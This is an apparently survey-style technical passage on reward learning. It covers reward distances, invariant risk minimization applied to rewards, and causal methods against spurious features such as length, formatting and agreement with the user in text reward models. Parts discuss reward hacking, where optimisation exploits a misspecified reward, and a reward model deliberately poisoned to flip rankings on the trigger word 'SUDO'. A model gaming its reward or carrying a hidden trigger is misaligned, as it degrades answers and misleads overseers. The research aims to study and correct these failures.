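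A test on Reacher was less encouraging. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance from samples, on a scale where the maximum is 2. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose distance should be 0, scored 0.90. A reward with a second, less valuable target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38, and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, so the estimate can rank candidates, but an engineer could not use it to judge whether the best candidate is good enough. Skalse and colleagues think the estimate is too high because it adds up absolute differences, so noise always increases it.

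### One known environment or any environment

STARC's lower bound is consistent with the argument that no single distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because STARC defines a separate distance for each environment. In an environment where the agent's actions make no difference, every reward ranks all policies as equal, so the STARC distance between any two rewards is zero.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
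|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the dynamics | None | A transition model | At least samples from the environment |
| Upper bound on regret | Yes, relative to the size of the reward | None proved | Yes, relative to the achievable range of returns |
| Lower bound on worst-case regret | No | No | Yes |
| Where the guarantee applies | Any dynamics, if coverage is adequate | Nowhere | The environment used in the calculation |

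STARC and EPIC give different distances for the robot at the junction, whose true reward was for being at the charger and whose learned reward was for turning left. While the charger is on the left, each policy earns the same return under both rewards, so the STARC distance is zero. After the charger and the cupboard change places, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, and the STARC distance is at its maximum. The EPIC distance does not depend on the layout. With equal weight on every combination of starting place, action and next place, it is about 0.8 both before and after the swap.

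A STARC distance measured in the training environment can therefore miss the errors that matter when the dynamics change. Skalse and colleagues reply that the distance can be calculated with the new environment's dynamics, and they do not consider the dependence a meaningful limitation. This works if an engineer can simulate the new environment or collect samples from it. For changes that nobody has anticipated, only EPIC of the three has a guarantee, though a weak one.

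### Distances from 2025

Later work compares rewards using less complete data and ties distances more closely to particular uses. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider cases where rewards are known for only a small share of transitions. In a grid of 100 squares, EPIC averages over at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the rewards come only from recorded behaviour, the rewards for the other transitions are undefined. DARD has the same problem to a lesser degree. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that STARC requires a value function, because computing one can take about as much computation as learning a policy.

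The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds further averages to the canonical step so that it tolerates missing transitions. In tests across seven domains, including StarCraft II and a set of hospital records, it placed rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour closer together than the older distances did, and rewards from different agents further apart. This is evidence that the distance can distinguish agents, but not evidence about regret, which is what matters when training a policy on the reward.

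*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* defines several distances for different purposes. One is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment, so it would not detect the error in the three-state example as long as A is reachable. Another is unaffected by differences in reward for state-action pairs that no policy can reach.

### When nobody knows the true reward

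In all the experiments that relate these distances to regret, the true reward was available. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards, as a benchmark does, but an engineer with a new task seldom has such a dataset.

Theoretical work can compare rewards directly without knowing the true reward, which appears in the mathematics as an unknown. Skalse and Abate's analysis of wrong demonstrator models relies on STARC, as does *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

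For practical cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a proxy reward on a large set of human data, then comparing it with rewards that took fewer resources to learn. EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the proxy, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But this bound requires knowing how far the proxy is from the true reward, and a proxy learned from people's answers can be misidentified too.

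They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data. If many of these rewards lie close together, they are more likely to be right, and interpretability work on one would give some assurance about the rest. This argument is reasonable when the methods make independent errors, but a spurious feature in shared training data can mislead them all in the same way. For example, every network that learns from large red boxes and small blue ones may come to depend on colour, and these networks would form a tight cluster around the wrong reward.

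Disagreement between two rewards is more informative than agreement. In the earlier box example, suppose one reward puts all its weight on size and the other puts a weight of 1 on size and 3 on colour. Their EPIC distance is 0 over the two boxes in the training data, but about 0.58 with equal coverage of all four combinations of size and colour, so at least one of them must be wrong about some box. The distance doesn't identify which reward is wrong, but the annotator's next comparison should be the pair of boxes that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

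## The view that a reward should hold across environments

Comparing reward models may miss a spurious feature that they all learned from the same data. Researchers who favour invariance look instead at where the data came from. Preference comparisons and demonstrations usually come from several sources, such as different annotators or laboratories, and a spurious feature probably accompanies the goal more reliably in some sources than in others. Training can therefore favour a reward that fits every source in the same way.

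*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. In one country 90% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another 80% do. A model trained on the pooled photographs learns to treat green as a sign of a cow. If the countries are kept separate during training, the model can detect that the link between green and cows varies by country, while the shape of a cow does not. Machine learning routinely shuffles data from different sources together, which destroys this information.

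### The objective and its penalty

Let $e$ stand for a source, which this literature calls an environment, and let $L^e(r)$ be the loss of a reward $r$ on the data from that source. For comparisons, the loss is minus the average logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of people's choices. Ordinary training minimizes the sum of these losses. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides the reward into a representation $\Phi$, which turns a state and action into features, and weights $w$, which turn the features into a reward. It requires the same weights to be the best ones in every source:

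$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e L^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} L^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Enforcing this exactly would mean solving a separate fitting problem for each source at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the requirement with a penalty, but a penalty has a loophole if $w$ can vary. Shrinking the features and enlarging the weights to compensate drives the penalty towards zero without changing the reward. They therefore fix $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ becomes the reward itself:

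$$\min_{r}\ \sum_e\left[L^e(r)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}L^e(w\,r)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The slope in the second term is zero when scaling the whole reward slightly up or down would not improve the fit to source $e$. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss.

### Two groups of annotators

Suppose two groups of annotators compare boxes for storing toys. In each pair, one box is large and the other small, and one is red and the other blue. Both groups choose the larger box 75% of the time. They also care about sturdiness, which the reward model cannot observe. Red boxes happen to be sturdier in both groups' storerooms, so the first group chooses the red box 90% of the time and the second group 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that size and colour are independent given which box wins.

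Taken alone, colour predicts the choices better than size does. But if a feature agrees with the choice a share $p$ of the time, its best Bradley–Terry weight is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives different answers for colour in the two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight for size | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Best weight for colour | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both groups gives colour a compromise weight of 1.73. The first group's choices would fit better if the whole reward were a little larger, and the second group's if it were a little smaller, so both slopes differ from zero:

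| Reward | Weight for size | Weight for colour | Total loss | Sum of squared slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.709 | 0.0067 |
| Colour only | 0 | 1.73 | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| Size only | 1.10 | 0 | 1.125 | 0 |

The reward from ordinary training ranks a small red box above a large blue one. A large enough $\lambda$ reverses this, because the only rewards with zero slope in both groups are the size-only reward and a reward of zero everywhere, which fits worse. But the ordinary reward's slopes are small, so $\lambda$ must exceed 62 for the size-only reward to beat it. The size-only reward also predicts only 75% of the annotators' choices instead of 85%, because it ignores color, which was a useful cue in both storerooms but may not be in the next.

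If both groups had chosen the red box 90% of the time, the best weight for colour would be 2.20 in each. Ordinary training would find that weight, both slopes would be zero, and the penalty would have no effect.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits. A network had to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. They then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Training with the penalty reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A method that ignored colour could expect at most 75%.

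Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the settings behind this result, including $\lambda$, were chosen partly for their accuracy on the test set. An engineer facing an unknown change has no such test set. When they chose the network by its training objective in their own version of the experiment, it did worse on the test set than always answering zero.

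### What has to be true of the sources

The guarantee rests on assumptions about the data that a reward model's accuracy cannot confirm:

- *The engineer knows which source each example came from.* A random split won't do, because both halves would then show the same correlations. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can create differences, but it may also disturb the relationship that ought to be stable.
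- *The spurious relationship differs between the sources.* *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, deliberately builds training sets in which the shortcuts vary in strength.
- *The intended relationship is the same in every source.* People's mistakes can break this condition. If one in ten of the second group's choices were a random slip to the other box, its rate for the larger box would fall from 75% to 70% and the best weight for size from 1.10 to 0.85. The penalty would then count against size as well, although both groups want the same thing.
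- *There are more sources than spurious features.* Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove this for linear models with unlimited data. With fewer sources, some reward that uses spurious features satisfies the requirement and also fits better than the correct one.

The last condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose one box in each pair also has a sticker, and the first group chooses that box 80% of the time and the second group 90%. Colour and sticker are each unstable, but a reward that adds them has the same best weight, 1.79, in both groups. Two groups were enough to exclude colour alone, but not colour and sticker together. A camera image may contain hundreds of such features, and few laboratories have hundreds of distinct sources. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires many environments, though they observe that two often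 suffice in practice.

The correlation between the spurious feature and the choice must differ across these sources, whereas the identifiability view requires two experts' dynamics to differ enough to meet a rank condition.

### Failures of the penalty itself

Kamath and colleagues found cases where all of these conditions hold and the penalty still makes the result worse. One case corresponds to the box example with both groups choosing the larger box 95% of the time instead of 75%. The size-only reward still has zero slope in both groups, but so does a reward that gives size a weight of 2.94 and colour a weight of 2.04. This second reward fits better, so a strong penalty selects it. Ordinary training would have given colour a weight of only 1.73. If reward grows in proportion to size, a small red box now scores higher than any blue box that is larger by less than 69% of the difference between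 small and large.

This happens because the slope only measures whether the whole reward should be scaled up or down. The original requirement, which allows the response to the features to be refit for each source, would rule out the mixed reward. Adding more groups would not necessarily help. In a closely related case with squared-error loss, Kamath and colleagues show that the penalty selects the same solution however many groups are added, as long as each favours red more than 72% of the time.

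Sampling noise causes a different problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the stable feature was equally reliable and shifted its reliability by up to half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. When they forced the slopes to be exactly zero, the only solution was to predict nothing. A moderate $\lambda$ still worked, but above some value the result abruptly collapsed to that same solution. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to remove the spurious feature but not so large that it removes the stable one too, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

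Arjovsky and colleagues could not extend their guarantee to nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a nonlinear predictor that uses the right features for nearly all training examples and the spurious ones everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero because the examples on which it uses spurious features are exponentially rare in the training data. On sufficiently different test data, it uses spurious features for nearly every example, and if the spurious correlation has reversed, it is almost always wrong. The proof does not show that training would find such a predictor. Still, a low penalty on the training sources is no evidence that a neural reward model will behave well on a very different source.

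### Experts who do the same task differently

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) applied the penalty to inverse reinforcement learning in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They believed they were the first to use causal invariance to recover rewards. The usual procedure pools demonstrations from all experts and labels every step as expert behaviour. If most of the experts happen to prefer one route, the learned reward may favour that route instead of the destination.

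The paper treats the differences between experts as interventions, meaning changes to one part of the data-generating process that leave the rest unchanged. Experts may differ in the dynamics they work under, where they start or their personal preferences, and the paper concentrates on preferences. Its key assumption is that all the experts are near-optimal and at least partly pursue the same underlying reward. The probability that a given action in a given state counts as expert behaviour should then be the same for every expert.

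For maximum-entropy IRL, the penalty has a simple closed form. Let $\varphi(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory, which a neural network computes, and let $p$ be the distribution over trajectories that the current reward implies. The penalty for expert group $e$ is

$$\Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim e}[\varphi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p}[\varphi(\tau)]\,\Big\rVert^2$$

Without the penalty, fitting stops when the model's average features match those of all the experts combined. The penalty is smallest when the model matches each group separately. If one group's route passes through a corridor and another's doesn't, no single model can match both on a feature that counts visits to the corridor. The network can lower the penalty by giving that feature less influence and relying on features that all the routes share, such as progress towards the goal.

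As a side effect, the formula also requires every group's average features to be equal, because each must equal the same model average. A cautious driver and a hurried one may both care about the distance they leave to pedestrians and still leave different distances. The penalty would discourage that feature even though it matters to both. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching the distribution of features between environments can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because the features that matter can vary too.

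Ovinnikov and colleagues first tried the method in a small grid, where an agent travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts each took a different path, one far more common than the others. The paper's text gives the group sizes as 40, 10 and 1 trajectories, but the figure's caption gives 400, 25 and 3. Plain maximum-entropy IRL, with or without a penalty on large weights, learned a reward concentrated on the demonstrated paths. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all three paths, and more so when the penalty was stronger. In a second grid, five groups of experts all moved towards a goal on the right. The invariance penalty recovered a reward that increased from left to right, but a smoothness penalty did not.

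The evidence from the grids consists of pictures of the learned rewards. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that such a reward would be easier to reuse if someone added obstacles, but the grid results do not include that test. The appendix also contains an error: its formula for updating the feature network is not the gradient of the penalty above. The formula shrinks the feature in every state by the same proportion, even where experts and model agree. If the program used that formula, this shrinkage may explain part of the result.

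### Simulated robots with altered physics

The larger experiment used five walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task, Ovinnikov and colleagues took a trained policy, added random noise to its action with probability 0.3 at each step, and recorded ten trajectories. They learned rewards with AIRL, GAIL (an imitation method whose discriminator they reused as a reward), and MEIRL (a version of maximum-entropy IRL for large problems). They ran each method without a penalty, with a penalty that keeps the reward smooth, and with the invariance penalty.

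They then changed the physics and trained a new policy from scratch on each finished reward for a million steps. The changes were random perturbations of the robot's body mass, the range of its joints, the control range of its motors, or the friction of the ground. The table gives the average true return over five training runs when body mass changed:

| | Ant | Walker2D | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
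|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3168 | 3565 | 3120 | 4341 | 4774 |
| AIRL, no penalty | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2046 | 4452 |
| AIRL, smoothness | 1194 | 3388 | 3383 | 4389 | 1789 |
| AIRL, invariance | 1880 | 4163 | 3335 | 4478 | 5108 |
| GAIL, no penalty | −746 | 328 | 1638 | 886 | 123 |
| GAIL, smoothness | 221 | 553 | 1832 | 1404 | 77 |
| GAIL, invariance | 230 | 1173 | 2637 | 2366 | 550 |
| MEIRL, no penalty | −67 | 169 | 3 | −177 | 56 |
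| MEIRL, smoothness | −365 | 917 | 1045 | −335 | 1001 |
| MEIRL, invariance | 153 | 2520 | 2351 | 1372 | 3100 |

The invariance penalty has the best average in 14 of the 15 comparisons here, and in 55 of 60 across all four kinds of perturbation. The five exceptions are AIRL on Hopper (for mass and friction), GAIL on HalfCheetah (for friction) and MEIRL on Ant (for joint range and friction). With AIRL, the penalty helped over a wide range of body-mass perturbation sizes in three of the five tasks and made little difference in the other two.

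The result is consistent, but several features of the experiment probably make it look stronger than it is. The researchers chose the penalty strength that performed best on each task. They tried four nonzero strengths of the invariance penalty in combination with three settings of the smoothness penalty, so the invariance rows may represent the best of up to twelve settings, compared with two for smoothness alone. Results also varied widely between runs. The GAIL reward with the invariance penalty averaged 550 on Humanoid, with a standard deviation of 1692. Choosing the best of many noisy results raises the reported average even if the penalty has no effect. Ovinnikov and colleagues name the lack of an automatic way to set the strength as the method's main limitation.

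For AIRL, smoothness alone accounts for much of the gain on Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah, so the fairest test of invariance is to compare it with the smoothness rows. In that comparison, the margins for AIRL on those three tasks are small or negative. The margins are much larger for AIRL on Humanoid and for MEIRL on every task except Ant.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement has to do with the altered physics. Without the penalty, AIRL's reward scored between −4 and 0 on Walker2D under all four kinds of perturbation, so it apparently could not train a new policy there at all. Gleave and colleagues had the same trouble with AIRL in an unaltered maze. The penalty may help partly just by producing a reward that can train a second policy. It did not significantly improve the policies trained alongside the rewards.

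Finally, the "experts" for each task were noisy copies of one policy, so they differed by random errors and not by the preferences that motivate the method. The experiment supports using the penalty as a regularizer for rewards learned from inconsistent demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the penalty removes a specific spurious feature, because none of the robot tasks contained a known one.

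### Invariant policies

The same idea can apply directly to a policy, without learning a reward. In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) learn a shared representation of what the expert responds to and a separate representation of the noise in each environment. They train a classifier to predict which environment an observation came from using the shared representation, and adjust that representation until the classifier fails. The policy takes only the shared representation as input.

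In one test, the policy had to imitate doctors' decisions to put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. The researchers added a spurious variable that matched the doctors' decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 80% of the time in the test. Their method agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% to 79.4% for four standard imitation methods. Adding the IRM penalty to those four methods changed their accuracy by between −2.8 and +0.8 percentage points, and on simulated control tasks it generally brought no improvement and made training less stable. So the benefit came from the rest of the design, and the IRM gradient penalty, which Ovinnikov and colleagues rely on, did little here.

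The method of Bica and colleagues needs at least two environments that differ in their noise, and it assumes that the dynamics of the relevant part of the state stay the same. A policy learned this way can ignore new scenery, but there is no reason to expect it to cope with a heavier body or a weaker motor. A reward is more useful for those changes because one can train a new policy on it.

Researchers have also applied invariance to the critic, the network that predicts future return during reinforcement learning. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes versions that penalize the critic's prediction errors when those errors violate invariance across environments, and groups them with other causal methods. But a critic learns from an existing reward, so an invariant critic would still learn to predict a misidentified one.

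### When nobody has divided the data

Many datasets of human preferences have no useful division into sources, or the recorded division doesn't separate the spurious correlations. *ProME* (2026), a classification method, constructs environments as part of learning the representation, so it doesn't need source labels. The groups it constructs still have to differ in the spurious correlation and agree on the intended one. In the box example, splitting the comparisons by how well size predicts the preference would make size look unstable.

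Recent work on reward models has sought stability in other ways. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses adversarial training to remove information about the reward from the part of a text representation that should not affect the reward. Hwang and colleagues use the reasons people give for their choices, and also test their robot rewards on images with swapped background colours. Villin and colleagues choose the dynamics for each new demonstration, which is possible only while an expert is still available. When red boxes win equally often in every group of a finished dataset, a stated reason such as "because it is larger" supplies information that no penalty can extract from the choices.

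## Length, style and other spurious features in reward models for text

Without data divided by source, researchers working on text have mostly applied causal ideas by changing the training data or the network. They aim to make the reward model's score depend on the attributes that cause people to prefer an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, rather than on length or formatting.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, and the reward model gives it one score for each complete answer.

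### Features that change the score

By 2023, researchers had found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest two reasons why such features matter so much. First, a single number cannot capture everything people value in an answer, so training tends to keep what is easy to measure. Second, a policy can learn to write more more easily than it can learn to reason better.

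Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured several of these features in four recent reward models and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. To test the effect of length, they gave each reward model three answers to school maths problems: a wrong answer, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would rank both correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The older model ranked the normal-length version above the wrong answer no more often than chance, but ranked the padded version above it much more often. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

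The same study found effects of four other features:

- *Expressed confidence.* Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge.
- *Agreement with the user.* The researchers took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
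- *Position.* Results varied by 2% to 28% with the place of the correct answer in a list of options.
- *Resemblance to a particular language model's writing.* The correlation with reward was only about 0.1 on average, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size for some language models.

Reward models also respond to formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the cues they use. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4o. The model ranked 91.9% of pairs correctly when the better answer was also longer and more heavily formatted, but only 13.6% when the worse answer was, far below the 50% that guessing would give.

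### How optimisation amplifies the spurious part

In the Reacher task, a weight on speed that was too small to hurt accuracy still ruined the policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows in general how training a language model amplifies such a component. He writes the learned reward for an answer $z$ as

$$r(z) = \alpha\, q(z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(z)$$

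where $q$ is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, $s$ is a spurious feature, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true part. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the original language model $\pi_0$. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi(z) \propto \pi_0(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, q(z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(z)}{\lambda}\right)$$

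A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Since $\lambda$ divides the reward inside an exponential, a fixed difference in $s$ has a larger effect when $\lambda$ is smaller. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a difference of 0.8 in the spurious feature multiplies the odds of choosing an answer by 1.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and by 25 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Gans's Proposition 6 describes the effect on quality. Training multiplies the probability of producing answers of quality $q$ by a factor proportional to

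$$\exp(\alpha q/\lambda)\; m(q), \qquad m(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\exp\big((1-\alpha)s/\lambda\big)\,\middle|\, q\right]$$

If the spurious feature is unrelated to quality, $m$ is the same for every $q$. Answers then get longer, for example, but their quality still improves, though more slowly than with a correct reward. Quality can fall when the most extreme values of $s$ occur in poor answers, because $m(q)$ can then outweigh the factor for true quality.

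Gans gives an example with three possible answers and $\alpha = 0.6$:

| Answer | Original probability | True quality $q$ | Spurious feature $s$ | Learned reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The learned reward looks good on the original model's answers. Its correlation with true quality is 0.88, and if someone draws pairs of different answers from the model, it ranks 92% of them correctly. Its only mistake is to overrate the rare third answer. Applying the formula for $\pi$ shows how that mistake grows:

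| $\lambda$ | Probability of answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

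Moderate training helps because it mainly replaces answer 2 with answer 1. Stronger training then shifts the policy from answer 1 to answer 3, whose learned reward is 0.02 higher. Once $\lambda$ is below about 0.008, the trained policy is worse than the original, although its average learned reward is still rising.

Gans concludes that a larger $\lambda$ limits the damage from a misspecified reward. But it also gives up some of the benefit of a good one, and an engineer who sees only the learned reward can't tell from the fifth column how large to make $\lambda$. The alternative is to reduce the spurious part of the reward itself.

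### Training pairs that change one attribute

The most direct way to reduce a reward model's reliance on a spurious feature is to add training comparisons in which that feature doesn't predict which answer is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Crome. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the attributes that make an answer to a question good, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair in which the better answer is known.

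Such rewrites are imperfect. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, and the reward model could learn from the length. Crome therefore also takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them as ties. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so no difference between them should affect the score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores and $\sigma$ the logistic function, each tie adds this term to the training loss:

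$$-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The term is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. Both kinds of pair would help in the earlier box example, where the data determined only the sum of two weights. If a score is $a$ times accuracy plus $b$ times length, a pair that differs only in accuracy gives information about $a$, and a tie between a long and a short answer pushes $b$ towards zero.

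A neural network could still satisfy every tie by learning that length counts only when an answer is on topic, which would leave the bias in place for ordinary questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties on the original question. To make these, the language model rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the losing answer's style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, a set of tests that reword or decorate answers without changing their meaning, while the unrelated-question ties did best on the general benchmark RewardBench.

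Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% with a 9-billion-parameter network that compares two answers directly. RRM, an earlier method of adding training pairs, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of the 23 reWordBench transformations, and its overall accuracy there was up to 9.1 percentage points higher. But the relative drop in accuracy from RewardBench to reWordBench was 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM, so most of the improvement was in general accuracy rather than resistance to rewording.

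Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They did not train a policy on the reward. With 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%. With four answers, the figures were 28% and 14%. The ratio of wins to losses was about two to one in both cases, so by that measure Crome's advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection. GPT-4 is a questionable judge for this purpose, because earlier work reviewed in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found that it favours long answers even when they are wrong. Crome's choices were also more often correct on school maths problems, where no judge of style is needed.

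The method doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features in advance, but it relies on another language model, Gemini, to identify the features that make a response good. If Gemini mistakes a stylistic feature for a component of quality, the reward model will learn the same mistake from the new pairs. Replacing Gemini with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, still produced gains, though smaller ones.

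RM-Distiller also uses minimal edits. In one example, a wrong answer about Python says that `L[0]` gives the last element of a list, and the correction changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. These edits and two other changes to training raised the reward model's accuracy from 13.6% to 32.2% on pairs where the worse answer was longer and more heavily formatted. But when training started from an existing set of labelled preferences, RM-Distiller got 42.0% of those pairs right and an ordinary reward model got 43.2%.

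### Splitting the representation

A second remedy changes the network instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which takes the list of numbers $h$ that a language model uses to represent a question and answer, and encodes it in two parts. The causal part, $z^c$, is the only input to the reward. The other part, $z^n$, is meant to hold things like length and flattery. Training adjusts the encoder to minimize

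$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K(z^c) + \lambda_2\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda_3 K(z^n) - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. $K$ penalizes the information that a part carries about $h$, and $\hat h$ is an estimate of $h$ reconstructed from the two parts together. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a second network that predicts people's choices from $z^n$. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce this loss and the encoder to increase it.

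No term in this objective identifies length as spurious. If length predicts people's choices in the training data, successful adversarial training will remove it from $z^n$. Reconstruction still requires length, so it is likely to end up in $z^c$, where it affects the reward. The main term working against this is $K(z^c)$, which penalizes all information kept in the causal part.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in a test with a planted cue. The researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, the words appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with one trained on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but does not split it into two parts, lost 4.0.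 Most of the protection therefore seems to come from limiting information, and less of it from the split.

The study also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows results on maths problems similar to the training data:

| | Accuracy of the reward model (%) | Correct answers by the trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 66.9 |
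| Ordinary reward model | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

GoalRM, another earlier method, trains the representation to distinguish good answers from bad ones. CausalRM was the best of the four, but only slightly better than GoalRM. InfoRM was nearly as accurate as the ordinary reward model and resisted the planted cue much better, yet the policy trained with it ended up far worse than the starting policy. The researchers found that InfoRM's predicted reward and the true accuracy diverged during training, as they do in the lower rows of the table for Gans's example. Resisting one spurious feature therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will resist others.

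CausalRM does not require anyone to name the spurious features. On the maths answers, its average score hardly changed with length, while the other reward models' scores fell markedly for longer answers.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining is not always possible, for example when an engineer downloads a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes two corrections that leave the original network unchanged. The researchers slightly changed pairs of answers until the reward model reversed its ranking. They either had GPT-4o paraphrase the words that most influenced the score or added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. They also tested a reward model deliberately trained to reverse its ranking whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt.

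A small classifier then used the differences between the two answers' sparse-autoencoder features to tell altered pairs from ordinary ones. For paraphrased answers to harmful requests, its accuracy with one leading reward model was 94.6%, compared with 50.9% when it used the raw activations.

A reward model in use scores one answer at a time, so comparing pairs is not enough to repair it. The first correction, steering, finds the features whose average activity rises most when the text is altered, and suppresses them. The second adds a learned adjustment to the score:

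$$R_{\text{corr}} = R + w^\top \text{LayerNorm}(z) + b$$

Here $z$ lists the autoencoder's features, and LayerNorm rescales them to a standard range. $w$ and $b$ are fitted so that the reward models again rank altered pairs correctly, while the adjustment stays close to zero on ordinary text. The table gives results for the answers about harmful requests. Before correction, the reward models ranked every altered pair wrongly and every original pair correctly, by design.

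| Alteration | Altered pairs fixed by steering (%) | Altered pairs fixed by learned adjustment (%) | Original pairs still correct after adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 29.5 | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Added phrases | 25.2 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| Trigger word (poisoned model) | 95.1 | 21.3 | 97.7 |

The corrections work well for a cue that shows up in a few features, such as a trigger word or a stock phrase. They work much less well for paraphrases, which affect many features slightly. Results also depended on the data. With the same reward model, the learned adjustment fixed 51.7% of paraphrased pairs and 91.5% of trigger-word pairs on questions that test common misconceptions.

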